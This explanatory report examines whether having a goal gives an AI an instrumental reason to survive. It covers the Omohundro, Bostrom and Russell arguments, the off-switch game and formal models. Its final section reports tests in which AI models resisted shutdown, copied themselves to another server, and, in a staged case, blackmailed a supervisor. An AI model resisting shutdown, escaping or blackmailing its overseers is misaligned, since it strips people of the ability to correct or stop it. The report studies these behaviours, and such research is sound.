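# Instrumental self-preservation: does having a goal give an AI something at stake?

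## What it means for a machine to have something at stake

Instrumental self-preservation is the tendency of a system with a goal to keep itself running, because it cannot reach the goal once it has stopped. The idea comes from writing on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), where it serves as a warning that capable machines may resist shutdown. It also bears on whether a mind needs something at stake, as an animal has its life at stake, and whether a machine could meet that condition, which are questions from philosophy and neuroscience.

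One side of the dispute holds that machines have nothing to lose. Heylighen (2026) points out in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that an AI system whose electricity failed would stop and do nothing to get the power back, whereas a thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water. The philosopher Margaret Boden similarly says in *Robot says* that computers have no needs or cravings.

The other side holds that having a goal is enough to give a machine something at stake. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stay in working order, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is "dead". The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton says in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that a sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will make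 survival one of them, even if nobody gave it that goal.

The standard form of this argument comes from Russell, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, warned that even a chess-playing robot would try to prevent its own shutdown unless its designers took great care. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, asked what anyone could predict about a very intelligent machine without knowing its goals, and named survival as something that machines with very different goals would tend to pursue. Russell dismissed Hollywood's evil machine consciousness as "just silly" and saw the danger in machines that become very good at achieving something other than what people want. All three set out to predict dangerous behaviour, not to settle what intelligence requires, let alone what feeling requires. Anyone who uses their argument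 to settle those questions is adding a step of their own.

### Goals, homeostasis and autopoiesis

A system pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps to reach a final goal. The Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* gives the example of a runner whose final goal is to complete a marathon. Buying new trainers and going on longer and longer practice runs are instrumental goals. If the organisers cancel the race, the runner no longer needs the trainers. For someone who simply loves running, though, the practice runs may be a final goal, so whether a goal is final or instrumental depends on why someone pursues it.

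Survival can be a final goal, valued for its own sake, or an instrumental one, valued because it helps achieve something else. Bostrom notes that humans often seem to value it as a final goal. A designer could build an artificial agent that places no final value on its survival, but under a fairly wide range of conditions that agent would still "care instrumentally" about surviving.

A system that learns can also come to treat means as ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which the designers' final goal is for an agent to shut down. Because steps towards shutdown are useful, the agent may come to treat them as rewarding in themselves. It would then have to avoid shutting down to keep collecting that reward.

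Homeostasis is the process of keeping internal conditions, such as temperature, within the range in which a system survives. Anna Sarosiek describes it as living organisms' ability to stay in internal equilibrium while outside conditions change. Physiologists call the target value of an internal condition its set point. This target can change. For example, blood pressure rises briefly when a person stands up, which prevents fainting. The neuroscientist Anil Seth uses this example in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* to illustrate regulation that achieves stability through change.

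Autopoiesis is a system's continual production of its own parts and boundary. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word from the Greek for "self-production". The standard example is the living cell. Seth observes that a car factory makes cars from raw materials but does not make the factory itself. A cell uses nutrients to make more of itself, including its membrane. The membrane must let in matter and energy for production to continue, but it must also keep the cell separate from its surroundings, or the cell soon ceases to exist. According to the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, whose work Quanta Magazine summarises, a cell handles this tension by regulating what crosses the membrane based on its current needs, and this already makes it a rudimentary agent.

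Organisms both regulate themselves (homeostasis) and make their own parts (autopoiesis), but an engineer can build a device that regulates its own temperature and doesn't make its own parts. Much of the disagreement about machines is over whether self-regulation alone is enough to give a machine something at stake.

### Three senses of "at stake"

The phrase "at stake" covers at least three different things. This report uses its own labels for them, which do not appear in the works it discusses.

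A system has an instrumental stake if stopping would set back its goal. The goal is at risk, and the system's existence matters only as a means to it. A system has a constitutive stake if it goes on existing only through its own activity. The system itself is then at risk, and it needs no plan or goal beyond its own upkeep. Philosophers in the enactive tradition, which explains the mind through the self-maintenance of living bodies, add that such a system has standards of its own. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts norms that arise from an agent's need to maintain itself with norms that someone imposes from outside.

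A system has a felt stake if it experiences things going well or badly as good or bad. Psychologists call this positive or negative quality of experience valence. Bostrom deliberately kept valence out of his argument. He thought Omohundro's word "drive" was unhelpful because it suggests a felt tug on the will. He noted that people would not normally say someone has a "drive" to fill out a tax return, even though filing one helps with many other goals.

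A patient under deep general anaesthesia has something at stake in some senses but not in others. The patient's cells keep rebuilding themselves, and the patient's plans for next year still depend on waking up, but for the moment nothing feels good or bad. Five simpler cases make the boundaries between these senses clearer.

| Case | Instrumental stake | Constitutive stake | Felt stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
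| Thermostat | Only if holding a temperature counts as having a goal | No | No, on almost any view |
| Laptop that warns of a low battery | Doubtful: the warning serves the user's goals | No | No, on almost any view |
| Bacterium | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |
| Chess program that plans ahead | Yes, though it may have no way to act on it | No | Very probably not |
| Person | Yes, for most goals | Yes | Yes |

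A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a setting and switches the heating on or off. This loop has the same structure as homeostasis, but the thermostat regulates the room, not a condition on which its own existence depends. If the heating fails, the room gets cold but the thermostat is undamaged. Somebody else also chose the setting. Whether the thermostat has an instrumental stake depends on how "goal" is defined. A broken thermostat no longer keeps the room at 20 degrees, so under a broad definition its goal fares worse. Omohundro had in mind a more demanding kind of system, one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. A thermostat never compares possible actions, so it seems best to treat it as a borderline case whose classification matters little.

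The laptop comes closer to homeostasis because it depends on its battery's charge to run, but its owner has to recharge it. A robot vacuum cleaner drives back to its charger by itself. This behaviour prompted the computer scientist Robert Fisher to write, in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, that he was "pretty confident" his own machine had no fear of dying. Heylighen's remark about power cuts is fair for his example, an AI running in a data centre, where other people and equipment look after the electricity. But it is hard to extend to machines in general, because even an ordinary household product can take steps to restore its own energy supply.

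The vacuum cleaner has no constitutive stake. If it fails to reach the charger, its battery goes flat, but it stays intact and works again as soon as someone plugs it in. A growing bacterium that runs out of energy for long enough falls apart, and giving it sugar won't revive it. Bacterial spores are an exception, because they can lie almost inert for years. Heylighen and others call the bacterium's situation precarious, meaning that a disturbance or a shortage can easily interrupt the process that keeps it in existence.

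Some accounts are less strict. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) distinguishes a strong position, which ties autonomy to a metabolism that produces the organism, from a "soft" one that accepts synthetic kinds of self-maintenance. *OpenLife* (2026) counts an agent as having life-like autonomy if it acts in ways that contribute to its own continued existence. By that standard the vacuum cleaner arguably has a little autonomy, but it has no constitutive stake in the sense used here, since it does not exist *only* through what it does.

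Even on the strict definition, the "no" applies only to machines people have built so far. *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025) observes that artificial agents have been largely insulated from vulnerability and mortality, and includes both in a framework for agents that learn from reward. Di Paolo described to Quanta Magazine a robot whose skills fade if it does not use them and which can overheat if it does, so it must keep balancing the two risks to remain able to do anything. Heylighen says he does not want to reserve experience for biological organisms, but he claims that nobody can yet build a self-producing system as complex and sensitive as an organism.

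The bacterium is the hardest of the five cases. When it senses that food is getting scarcer or poison more concentrated, it keeps changing direction until its course improves. Biologists call this chemotaxis. The philosopher Evan Thompson (2011) writes that bacteria swim up a sucrose gradient because sucrose is food *for them*, and more of it is better than less. For this description to apply, he requires both self-production and, following Di Paolo, adaptivity, which is the capacity to register conditions as improving or deteriorating and to regulate self-production accordingly. A bacterium that turns away from poison appears to be adaptive in this sense.

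Some theorists doubt that the description is legitimate. *Living systems* asks why scientists should describe living things in terms of purpose and valuation when they avoid doing so for the rest of nature, and finds that the enactive approach and Maturana's original autopoietic approach answer differently. This doubt does not affect the constitutive verdict, which requires only that the bacterium keep itself going, not that anything be good or bad from its point of view.

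Whether a bacterium's self-preservation is instrumental depends on what we take its goal to be. If the goal is to stay alive, survival is the end itself. If the goal is to reproduce, survival is a means, but the bacterium does not plan to survive in order to reproduce. Even people who tie consciousness to life disagree about whether a bacterium feels anything. Seth contrasts biopsychism, the view that all living systems are conscious, with his own biological naturalism, which holds that only living systems are conscious, but perhaps not all of them.

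Unlike the bacterium, the chess program has no body to maintain, but it can have a goal in a fairly full sense, since it compares possible moves by how likely they are to lead to a win. It can't win games if someone has switched it off, a point that Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, considers simple enough for his nine-year-old nephew to explain to friends. But an ordinary chess program considers only positions on the board, and none of them represents being switched off. It therefore doesn't meet the condition stated in the Alignment Forum's *You can't get the coffee if you're dead*, that the agent be aware enough of the wider situation to connect its own shutdown with its failure to deliver. The program has an instrumental stake in staying on, but it cannot detect that stake.

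An instrumental stake depends on what a system steers towards, not on who chose the goal. A critic might object that the goal belongs to the programmers. Harvey (2024) regards AI systems as tools with no motivations of their own, and Heylighen says that an AI system can at best form goals subordinate to those of its users. This objection matters a good deal for whether the machine cares about winning, but much less for whether it has an instrumental stake.

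In a person, all three kinds of stake usually occur together. Someone who is choking is losing the oxygen her cells need, may never finish her novel, and is terrified. Because people are used to seeing the three together, they easily take evidence of one as evidence of the others.

### Survival, intelligence and consciousness

People also confuse three questions about the machine itself: whether it acts to survive, whether it is intelligent or understands anything, and whether it is conscious. Survival behaviour is the easiest to check because an observer can watch for it. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Seth also treats intelligence as a matter of what a system can do. He borrows his definition of consciousness from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be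 that organism. Seth considers intelligence and consciousness conceptually distinct, though he allows that some forms of intelligence may need consciousness in practice.

It is less clear where understanding belongs, because people use the word differently. Some mean only that a system uses information competently, and in that sense understanding belongs with intelligence. Others mean a grasp of significance that only a creature to which things matter can have.

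Intelligence, meaning, consciousness and feeling might not all require a stake, and authors who agree that machines lack one draw different conclusions. Heylighen grants that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show remarkable intelligence. He thinks that intelligence needs values to pick out what is relevant, but that LLMs absorb these from human writing and so need no stake of their own to be intelligent. He denies that they have a drive to survive or the capacity to feel. Di Paolo thinks that meaning requires a stake. He told Quanta Magazine that his overheating robot could not merely parrot words, because it would care about what they meant. Seth connects the self-maintenance of living bodies with consciousness, and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio connects homeostasis with feeling.

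The conclusion about survival behaviour looks the weakest of these. A machine does not need to produce its own parts, or to feel anything, to act in ways that keep it running. The vacuum cleaner does so through a simple routine that its makers installed, and a planning system that takes in enough of its situation might do so by reasoning from its goal. So the lack of a constitutive stake is poor evidence that a machine will let people switch it off. Nor is resistance to being switched off good evidence that a machine would mind stopping.

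## How a goal gives a machine a reason to survive

A planning machine could come to protect itself without any instinct for survival, just by working out what its goal requires. The reasoning needs five premises:

1. The system has a goal that reaches into the future.
2. It can act to advance that goal.
3. It would advance the goal less if someone switched it off.
4. It can see this: its model of the world includes its own shutdown and what that would do to the goal.
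5. It chooses whatever best serves the goal.

If all five hold, the system has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. It will act on that reason if it has a way to prevent shutdown that sets the goal back less than the risk of shutdown does.

The first three premises are enough to give a system an instrumental stake in surviving, because they imply that its goal will be achieved less well if it stops. If the other two also hold, the system will act on that stake, but an ordinary chess program does not meet the fourth.

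Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell each state some of these premises and leave others implicit. Bostrom comes closest to stating them all. He supposes that the goal "extends some way into the future" and that an agent still around later can often act to make success more likely. He adds that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons, and he defines intelligence partly as skill in choosing means to ends. Omohundro's definition of an intelligent system includes acting for the goal and choosing the actions most likely to achieve it. He also states that a robot that is off plays no chess. He mentions the ability to model the effects of one's actions only when he discusses machines that rewrite themselves, and he assumes without saying so that the goal extends into the future. Russell's short versions of the argument usually state only that a dead machine cannot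 achieve its purpose.

### From a chess robot to a utility function

Omohundro meant his argument to apply to any AI design, including neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms. His chess robot values only chess, so it would rate letting someone turn it off as a very bad choice. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) argues that if the robot expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, permanently stopping the roboticist becomes a useful subgoal, because nothing in a goal made up only of chess wins counts against murder. The same reasoning would lead the robot to harden its body against damage and keep backup copies of its data.

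A robot with one goal can easily rank its options, but one that plays both chess and checkers has to decide how much of one game to give up for the other. Economists handle such trade-offs with a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome.

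Omohundro uses the expected utility theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann, to explain why a machine would behave as if it had a utility function. On his reading, an agent either behaves as if it maximises expected utility or leaves itself open to exploitation, where it loses resources and gets nothing it values in return. He gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person could drive in circles forever, burning fuel without ending up better off. Competitors in markets and in nature exploit such flaws, but only the ones they have found. A machine that can inspect and rewrite its own code would have an incentive to remove flaws that nobody has exploited yet, so Omohundro expects self-improving machines to end up close to the economist's ideal of a rational agent.

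The case for self-preservation can be stated without a utility function, as in the one-sentence version Omohundro published in 2016. Utility theory mainly supports the premise that the system chooses what best serves its goal, and it gives a way to weigh survival against other things.

Consistency doesn't determine what an agent values. An agent that ranked its own shutdown above everything else could be consistent, and it would try to shut itself down. Omohundro accepts this, but he calls such goals "perverse" and thinks they don't matter for most real systems. He is more dismissive of the objections he heard at his lectures, including that the argument applies only to evolved systems or only to emotional ones. He seems right about those two, since none of the five premises mentions evolution or emotion.

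### Why machines with different goals would share this one

Bostrom's argument about survival starts from the problem of predicting what an intelligent machine will do. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine might want only to count the grains of sand on an island, or to calculate pi for ever. If so, people can't tell much about what a machine will pursue from its intelligence alone. They might still predict its behaviour from what its designers intended or, if it is a digital copy of a human brain, from the person it copies. Bostrom's third method is to look for means, such as survival, that would help with almost any goal.

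Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis states that certain instrumental values are "convergent", meaning that an agent that attains them is more likely to achieve its goal, and that this holds for "a wide range of final goals" and in many different situations. He infers that these values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He restated the thesis in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

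The thesis combines two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that staying in existence helps with most goals, whether or not any machine notices. The second is a prediction about what machines will do. Bostrom relies on a machine's intelligence to get from the first claim to the second, which is why he writes mainly about a hypothetical superintelligence that reasons far better than any human. He also words the thesis more cautiously than many retellings do, using "likely" and "many", although in the sentence leading up to it he uses the much stronger phrase "almost any intelligent agent".

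Under this thesis, the sand counter and the pi calculator both have a reason to survive, because they will count more grains and find more digits if they keep running. Neither needs to value running for its own sake. A machine whose only goal was to finish one count of the sand would have no reason to keep running once it was sure of its count, whereas people usually still want to live after they retire.

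Bostrom claims only that an agent with work left to do would care about its survival "to some degree", so other considerations could outweigh survival. He also thinks that software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy.

### Drive, goal or action?

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", a definition that doesn't involve feeling. The word still suggests a comparison with animals, which Omohundro sometimes makes himself. In 2013 he described these tendencies as like human or animal drives, in that a system acts on them unless something contradicts them. Bostrom, who made the tax-return comparison to show what was wrong with the word "drive", kept the idea but wrote of instrumental goals and values instead.

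The computer scientist Bill Hibbard thought even "goal" was too strong a word for self-preservation. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2014) starts from an agent that picks every action to maximise utility over time and has no drives or goals beyond those in its utility function. If it guards its power supply, it does so because that raises expected utility, just as moving a bishop might in a game of chess. Hibbard therefore calls such behaviour "unintended instrumental actions". He worried that people would otherwise imagine a survival drive at odds with the agent's utility function.

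The distinction matters because the two pictures predict different behaviour. A drive in the animal sense persists even after it stops being useful, whereas an action chosen purely for its results should disappear as soon as the results change. If a chess robot learned that shutting down for an hour would win it more games, Hibbard's agent would shut down with no reluctance to overcome.

Hibbard is right about his idealised agent, but real machines have to take shortcuts, as his own Othello program did. He wrote it in 1980 to score board positions by adding up several features, and it learned from play how to weight them. It improved greatly once he added a feature for the number of moves open to it minus the number open to its opponent. After that, nobody in his university department could beat it. Having more moves available than its opponent was only a means to winning, yet the program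 had a standing preference for it because it couldn't calculate every game to the end. A machine might have a preference for staying on in the same way. It is fair to call such a preference an "instrumental goal", which doesn't imply that the machine feels anything.

Hibbard also points out a gap in the standard mathematics. His basic framework assumes that the agent will keep acting and cannot die or break down. An agent that used this model literally would have no reason to protect itself, because it could not represent its own end. Later in the book, he uses more flexible models to deal with such cases.

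### What the coffee robot calculates

Russell illustrates the argument with a robot sent to fetch coffee. In the June 2016 issue of Scientific American, he wrote that the robot would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. In slides for a January 2017 conference, Russell (2017) used the example to answer people who propose simply leaving out "human" goals such as self-preservation. He replied that death "isn't bad per se" but makes the coffee hard to fetch. That April, in the TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) gave the line its best-known form, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell's *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence* (2020) sets out the example as a short chain of reasoning that ends with the robot using a Taser on the other customers in Starbucks.

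In all these versions, Russell held that a machine's wish to survive follows from having a purpose. In Scientific American he wrote that the wish is "not innate" and that humans do not introduce it either. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind he credited the observation to Omohundro and denied that it had anything to do with a survival instinct "or other biological notion". So when Russell says that a machine will wish to preserve its own existence, he means that its purpose gives it a reason to do so, not that it has anything like an animal's fear of death.

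Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance someone will switch the robot off if it leaves its switch alone, and that it otherwise always gets the coffee. It then succeeds 90% of the time. Disabling the switch removes this risk but takes time. Suppose the delay makes the robot fail 2% of the time, perhaps because the café closes. A robot that cares only about getting the coffee will disable the switch, because that raises its chance of success from 90% to 98%.

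The robot's existence has no value of its own in this calculation. How badly the robot "wants" the coffee doesn't matter either. If a successful trip is worth 1,000 points instead of 1, the comparison becomes 980 against 900, and disabling the switch is still the better choice. The robot is comparing the risk it removes by disabling the switch with the loss from doing so. If the risk of shutdown were 1% and the loss were still 2%, the robot would leave the switch alone, because it would then succeed 99% of the time instead of 98%.

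This slightly qualifies something Russell said in a debate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun and others, which *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes. He described a toy Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that makes choices step by step under uncertainty. The only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some probability, "however small", of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the agent will necessarily press the button. That is true only if pressing it doesn't reduce the amount of coffee the agent fetches, because otherwise a small enough risk of being switched off isn't worth removing.

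Designers could try to exploit this by adding a penalty for disabling the switch. In the original example, disabling it raises the robot's chance of getting the coffee by only eight percentage points, so any penalty worth more than 0.08 of a coffee would deter it. But a penalty for tampering with the switch doesn't cover locking the door or hiding from the owner. Omohundro predicted that a capable system would treat barriers to modifying itself as problems to solve, and the same worry applies here.

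### A robot with a reason to keep its switch

Russell's remedy is to change the goal. He proposed that a machine should aim only to realise human values, start out uncertain what those values are, and learn about them from people's choices. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Russell and three colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, worked out how this would affect a machine's incentive to disable its off switch.

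The game has two players, a human and a robot, and the robot moves first. It can act immediately without consulting the human, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose an action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Both players want the outcome that is best for the human, but the robot doesn't know how good its proposed action would be for her.

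Suppose the robot assigns a 0.7 probability to the action being worth +10 to the human and a 0.3 probability to it being worth −10. If she knows the action's value, she will allow it if it is good and stop it if it is bad.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.7) | If the action is bad (0.3) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
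| Wait for the human | +10 | 0 | 7 |

Waiting is worth 3 more than acting at once because the human prevents a 0.3 chance of losing 10. The robot therefore does better if its switch works. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. They compare this to a theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Here the information is the human's choice, from which the robot learns whether its plan was good.

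The result depends on the human pressing the switch *because* the action is bad. If she pressed it at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 2, and the robot would do better to act. The result also depends on the robot losing nothing by waiting, facing only one decision, and having no source of information about what the human wants except the human herself. The paper acknowledges that if the robot could learn her preferences in some other way, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, find out what she wants, and only then decide.

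A robot that is certain of its objective loses the incentive to wait for a human's decision. If it is sure that an action is worth +10, it gets 10 whether it acts immediately or waits for a human who never makes mistakes, so it gains nothing from her judgement. If it expects her to press the off switch by mistake even once in a hundred times, waiting is worth only 9.9, and it should bypass her. Like the coffee robot, it then has a reason to avoid being switched off, even though its goal is to help her.

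An uncertain robot can still do better by deferring to a human who sometimes makes mistakes. In the 0.7 and 0.3 example, suppose the human judges wrongly 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6, still more than the 4 from acting at once. At a 30% error rate the two options tie, and at 40% waiting is worth only 3. When gains and losses are of equal size, the robot should defer as long as it thinks the human is less likely to misjudge the action than the action is to be bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a subtler model, in which people make more mistakes when little depends on the decision, and also found that the robot's uncertainty favors deferring while the human's mistakes count against it.

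A robot should sometimes ignore a human who tries to switch it off. The authors describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool and say that it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. When the TED host Chris Anderson asked whether one could hardwire a robot to comply with any attempt to switch it off, Russell called that "a terrible idea" and gave a similar example. But the robot acts on its own estimate of how reliable people are, so if it wrongly judged its owner to be as unreliable as a toddler, it would ignore her too.

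The robot also becomes less tolerant of human error as it learns what people want and grows more confident. At 95% confidence that an action is good, it should defer only if it expects the human to be wrong less than 5% of the time. Russell's answer to Anderson was that the robot will become more certain only as it becomes more correct. But that depends on the robot learning reliably, and a robot that had become confident and wrong would be the one people most needed to switch off. Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excessive uncertainty makes a robot less useful, and more so when it has more actions to choose from.

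The remedy also leaves the robot with more instrumental reason to survive than Russell's description suggests. He told the TED audience that his robot would have "no interest in preserving its existence whatsoever". That is true if he meant that it places no final value on existing. But in the example above, if lightning destroyed the robot before it could consult anyone, the human would lose an expected value of 7. The robot would therefore have a reason to shelter from the storm, even though it would not interfere with its off switch.

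## When a goal does and does not lead to self-preservation

The coffee robot example shows that one goal can give a machine a reason to survive. Bostrom's thesis is much harder to check because it covers "a wide range" of goals, and nobody knows which goals future machines will have.

### Picking goals at random

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, deals with this ignorance by picking goals at random. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and lists every way the world might turn out. Sia's desires give each outcome a utility, which is higher the more she likes it. Gallow assumes that we have no reason to expect a higher utility for one outcome than for another, that each utility is as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it, and that the utilities are independent of one another. For some results he also assumes they all come from the same bell curve. Sia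 then takes whichever action has the highest expected utility.

In a one-off choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. If the choice is between allowing her shutdown and preventing it, and we know nothing else, the chance that she prevents it is 50%, because every set of desires that favours staying on is matched by an equally probable set that favours shutting down.

When Sia has more options, or several choices in a row, the odds are no longer even. Gallow finds three biases, the first of which is towards actions that leave less to chance. An action with one certain result is worth the value of that result, which may be very high or very low. An action with many possible results is worth an average of their values, which is rarely extreme. The best option usually has an extreme value, so it is more often one with a certain result. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's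 example with three actions, Sia's chances of choosing them are 38%, 33% and 29%.

She also tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she can either keep her present desires and choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that are certain to make her choose *a*. Changing her desires leads to one outcome, and keeping them lets her pick the better of two others. If the values she places on the three outcomes all come from the same bell curve, keeping her desires is the best option two times in three.

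Similar reasoning explains the last bias, which is towards actions that leave Sia more choices later. Suppose someone offers her a different prize on each of five days, and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize has only a one-in-five chance of being her favourite, so the chance that she waits is four in five.

Gallow finds a bias towards more choices, but not towards survival as such. He separates the two with a game of Russian roulette. Sia, his hypothetical AI, can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her but offers her the same choice again if she lives. If her desires are random, she will probably play, because only playing can lead to further choices.

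The example works because staying safe ends the game. With an off switch, shutdown is usually what ends Sia's choices, while staying on keeps them open. If shutdown is like taking the first of the five prizes, she will avoid it four times in five. Gallow allows that his biases can coincide with self-preservation in particular decisions, and shutdown looks like an important one. So his results are weaker evidence against machines resisting shutdown than his 50% result suggests, though they make resistance depend on the details of the decision.

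The biases Gallow describes are still too weak to support Bostrom's argument. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used instrumental convergence to suggest that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligent machine. That requires machines to be likely to pursue survival and resources at humanity's expense, but these biases only make some choices likelier than others. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still very unlikely to pick either. Gallow also objects to Bostrom's inference that an agent will pursue what would help it. A billion dollars would help Gallow with his aims, but he isn't likely to seek it because of the time it would take and the risk of failure.

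The weak point in Gallow's own model is the assumption that a machine's desires are random. The orthogonality thesis is about which goals an intelligent machine *could* have, not how probable each one is. Gallow grants this assumption for the sake of argument, and he thinks it is fair to object that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task. Most random desires also look nothing like a goal, because they would give unrelated values to two worlds that differ by a single paperclip. A machine built to make paperclips would instead rank worlds by how many paperclips they contain.

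### Goals with more structure

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) start from more orderly goals. They divide the universe into regions and give the agent a utility function that adds up the value of each region's final state. The agent has a stock of resources, and its actions in a region can use up resources or produce more. It knows exactly what every sequence of actions would do and carries out the one with the highest utility.

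Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, perhaps the one where humans live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the agent can extract resources there without any lasting loss, and those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal plan exploits that region. The result still holds if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere is bigger than the most it could lose there.

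These theorems are about resources. The agent stands outside its environment, so nothing in the basic model can damage it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they can represent self-preservation "only crudely". One way is to add a state in which the agent permanently loses the ability to affect anything. An agent with useful work left would avoid that state for the same reason that it gathers resources. But every plan in the model ends with the agent halting, so it has no reason to keep running once it has finished. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that powerful AI systems will by default probably have incentives to preserve themselves, which goes somewhat beyond what they proved.

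This is consistent with Gallow. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume an agent that cares only about final results and is indifferent, or nearly so, to large parts of the world. Among Gallow's random desires, complete indifference to a region would almost never occur. The two models rest on different assumptions about what goals to expect, and proof can't settle which is right.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that bears more directly on shutdown. An agent will reliably try to stop people from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it to what it expects when somebody does. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent cares about the results of interfering with the button but not about the interference itself. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather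 eat something it has found in the street but drops it when he asks. A machine might similarly want to finish its task unless someone tells it to stop.

An essay published by Human Progress recommends giving machines goals that apply only while they are running and are always subject to further instructions. Such goals would remove the reason to resist shutdown, if training could reliably produce them.

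### People sent for coffee

Thorstad also points out that a machine may have many final goals, including respect for what people want. Survival might help with one goal and conflict with another, so nobody can predict whether the machine will try to preserve itself without knowing how it weighs them. Hinton claims that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will derive survival as one. When Quanta Magazine asked the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell about this, she called it "a very old argument" that gets intelligence wrong. She made a similar point about people, saying that someone sent for coffee doesn't start gathering all the world's resources or doing everything possible to avoid being stopped.

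Her description of people is right, but it doesn't refute the argument. Someone fetching coffee also wants to stay out of prison and keep their friends, and would lose far more by attacking the other customers than by coming back without coffee. They couldn't take over the world's resources if they tried, and hardly anyone is trying to stop them from getting coffee. Even the coffee robot left its switch alone when disabling it would have set back its goal more than the risk of being switched off did.

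If these conditions change, people behave more as Hinton expects. A parent driving a sick child to hospital will go to great lengths to avoid being stopped. Mitchell's own comparison also supports Hinton's expectation. She cited the writer Ted Chiang's view that big corporations are the entities that really do pursue one goal at any cost. Chiang wrote that capitalism will do "whatever it takes to prevent us from turning it off".

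What her example does undermine is Hinton's word "any". An agent can be intelligent, form subgoals and realise that it needs to survive to fetch the coffee, and still do almost nothing about it. Her other example is weaker. She observed that nobody expects Sora, a video generator, to worry about someone switching it off halfway through a video. But Sora doesn't plan around its own shutdown, so it fails a premise of the argument and can't count against it. (Di Paolo rejects Hinton's claim on the different ground that survival can't be a subgoal at all.)

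### What language models do when someone tries to stop them

Hinton believes the evidence already shows that AI can try to preserve itself. In a July 2025 lecture, he described a chatbot that copied itself to another server after learning it would be replaced, and concluded that it "really doesn't want to be shut down".

Quanta Magazine compared his account with transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The researchers had told the model to advance renewable energy at all costs and that nothing else mattered. They then showed it a company email announcing that it would be replaced because the company no longer wanted that goal. The email also included a way to escape. Quanta Magazine concludes that the chatbot cared about shutdown because a human told it to. That goes slightly too far, since the researchers told it to care about renewable energy, and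 Omohundro argues that such a goal is enough to give an AI a reason to avoid shutdown. But the researchers supplied the single overriding goal, the threat and the means of avoiding it, which left the model very little to work out for itself.

Anthropic's best-known test was similarly staged. Its model Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5pm. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Human Progress interprets this as a language model continuing a story. In the emails, colleagues lamented the coming shutdown as if a friend faced execution, and nearly every detail pointed towards blackmail.

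Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, used a plainer setting. Thorstad reports that they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to keep answering. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

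Instructions greatly affected how often the models resisted shutdown. When the user's message included an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, looked into the causes. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team ran a version of the maths test 1,000 times in each condition on the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

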